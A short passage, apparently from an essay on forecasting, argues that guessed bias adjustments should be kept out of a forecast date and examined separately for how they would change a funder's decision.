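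Only the first correction should be applied directly to the forecast date. The adjustments for enthusiasm and slow revision are guesses. A reader who adds ten years for one and subtracts ten for the other ends up with the original date, which now looks as though someone has checked it. It is more honest to leave these guesses out of the main figure and work out separately how each would affect the decision. If a funder's plan works with a date ten years earlier and with one ten years later, the funder doesn't need to know which bias is stronger.
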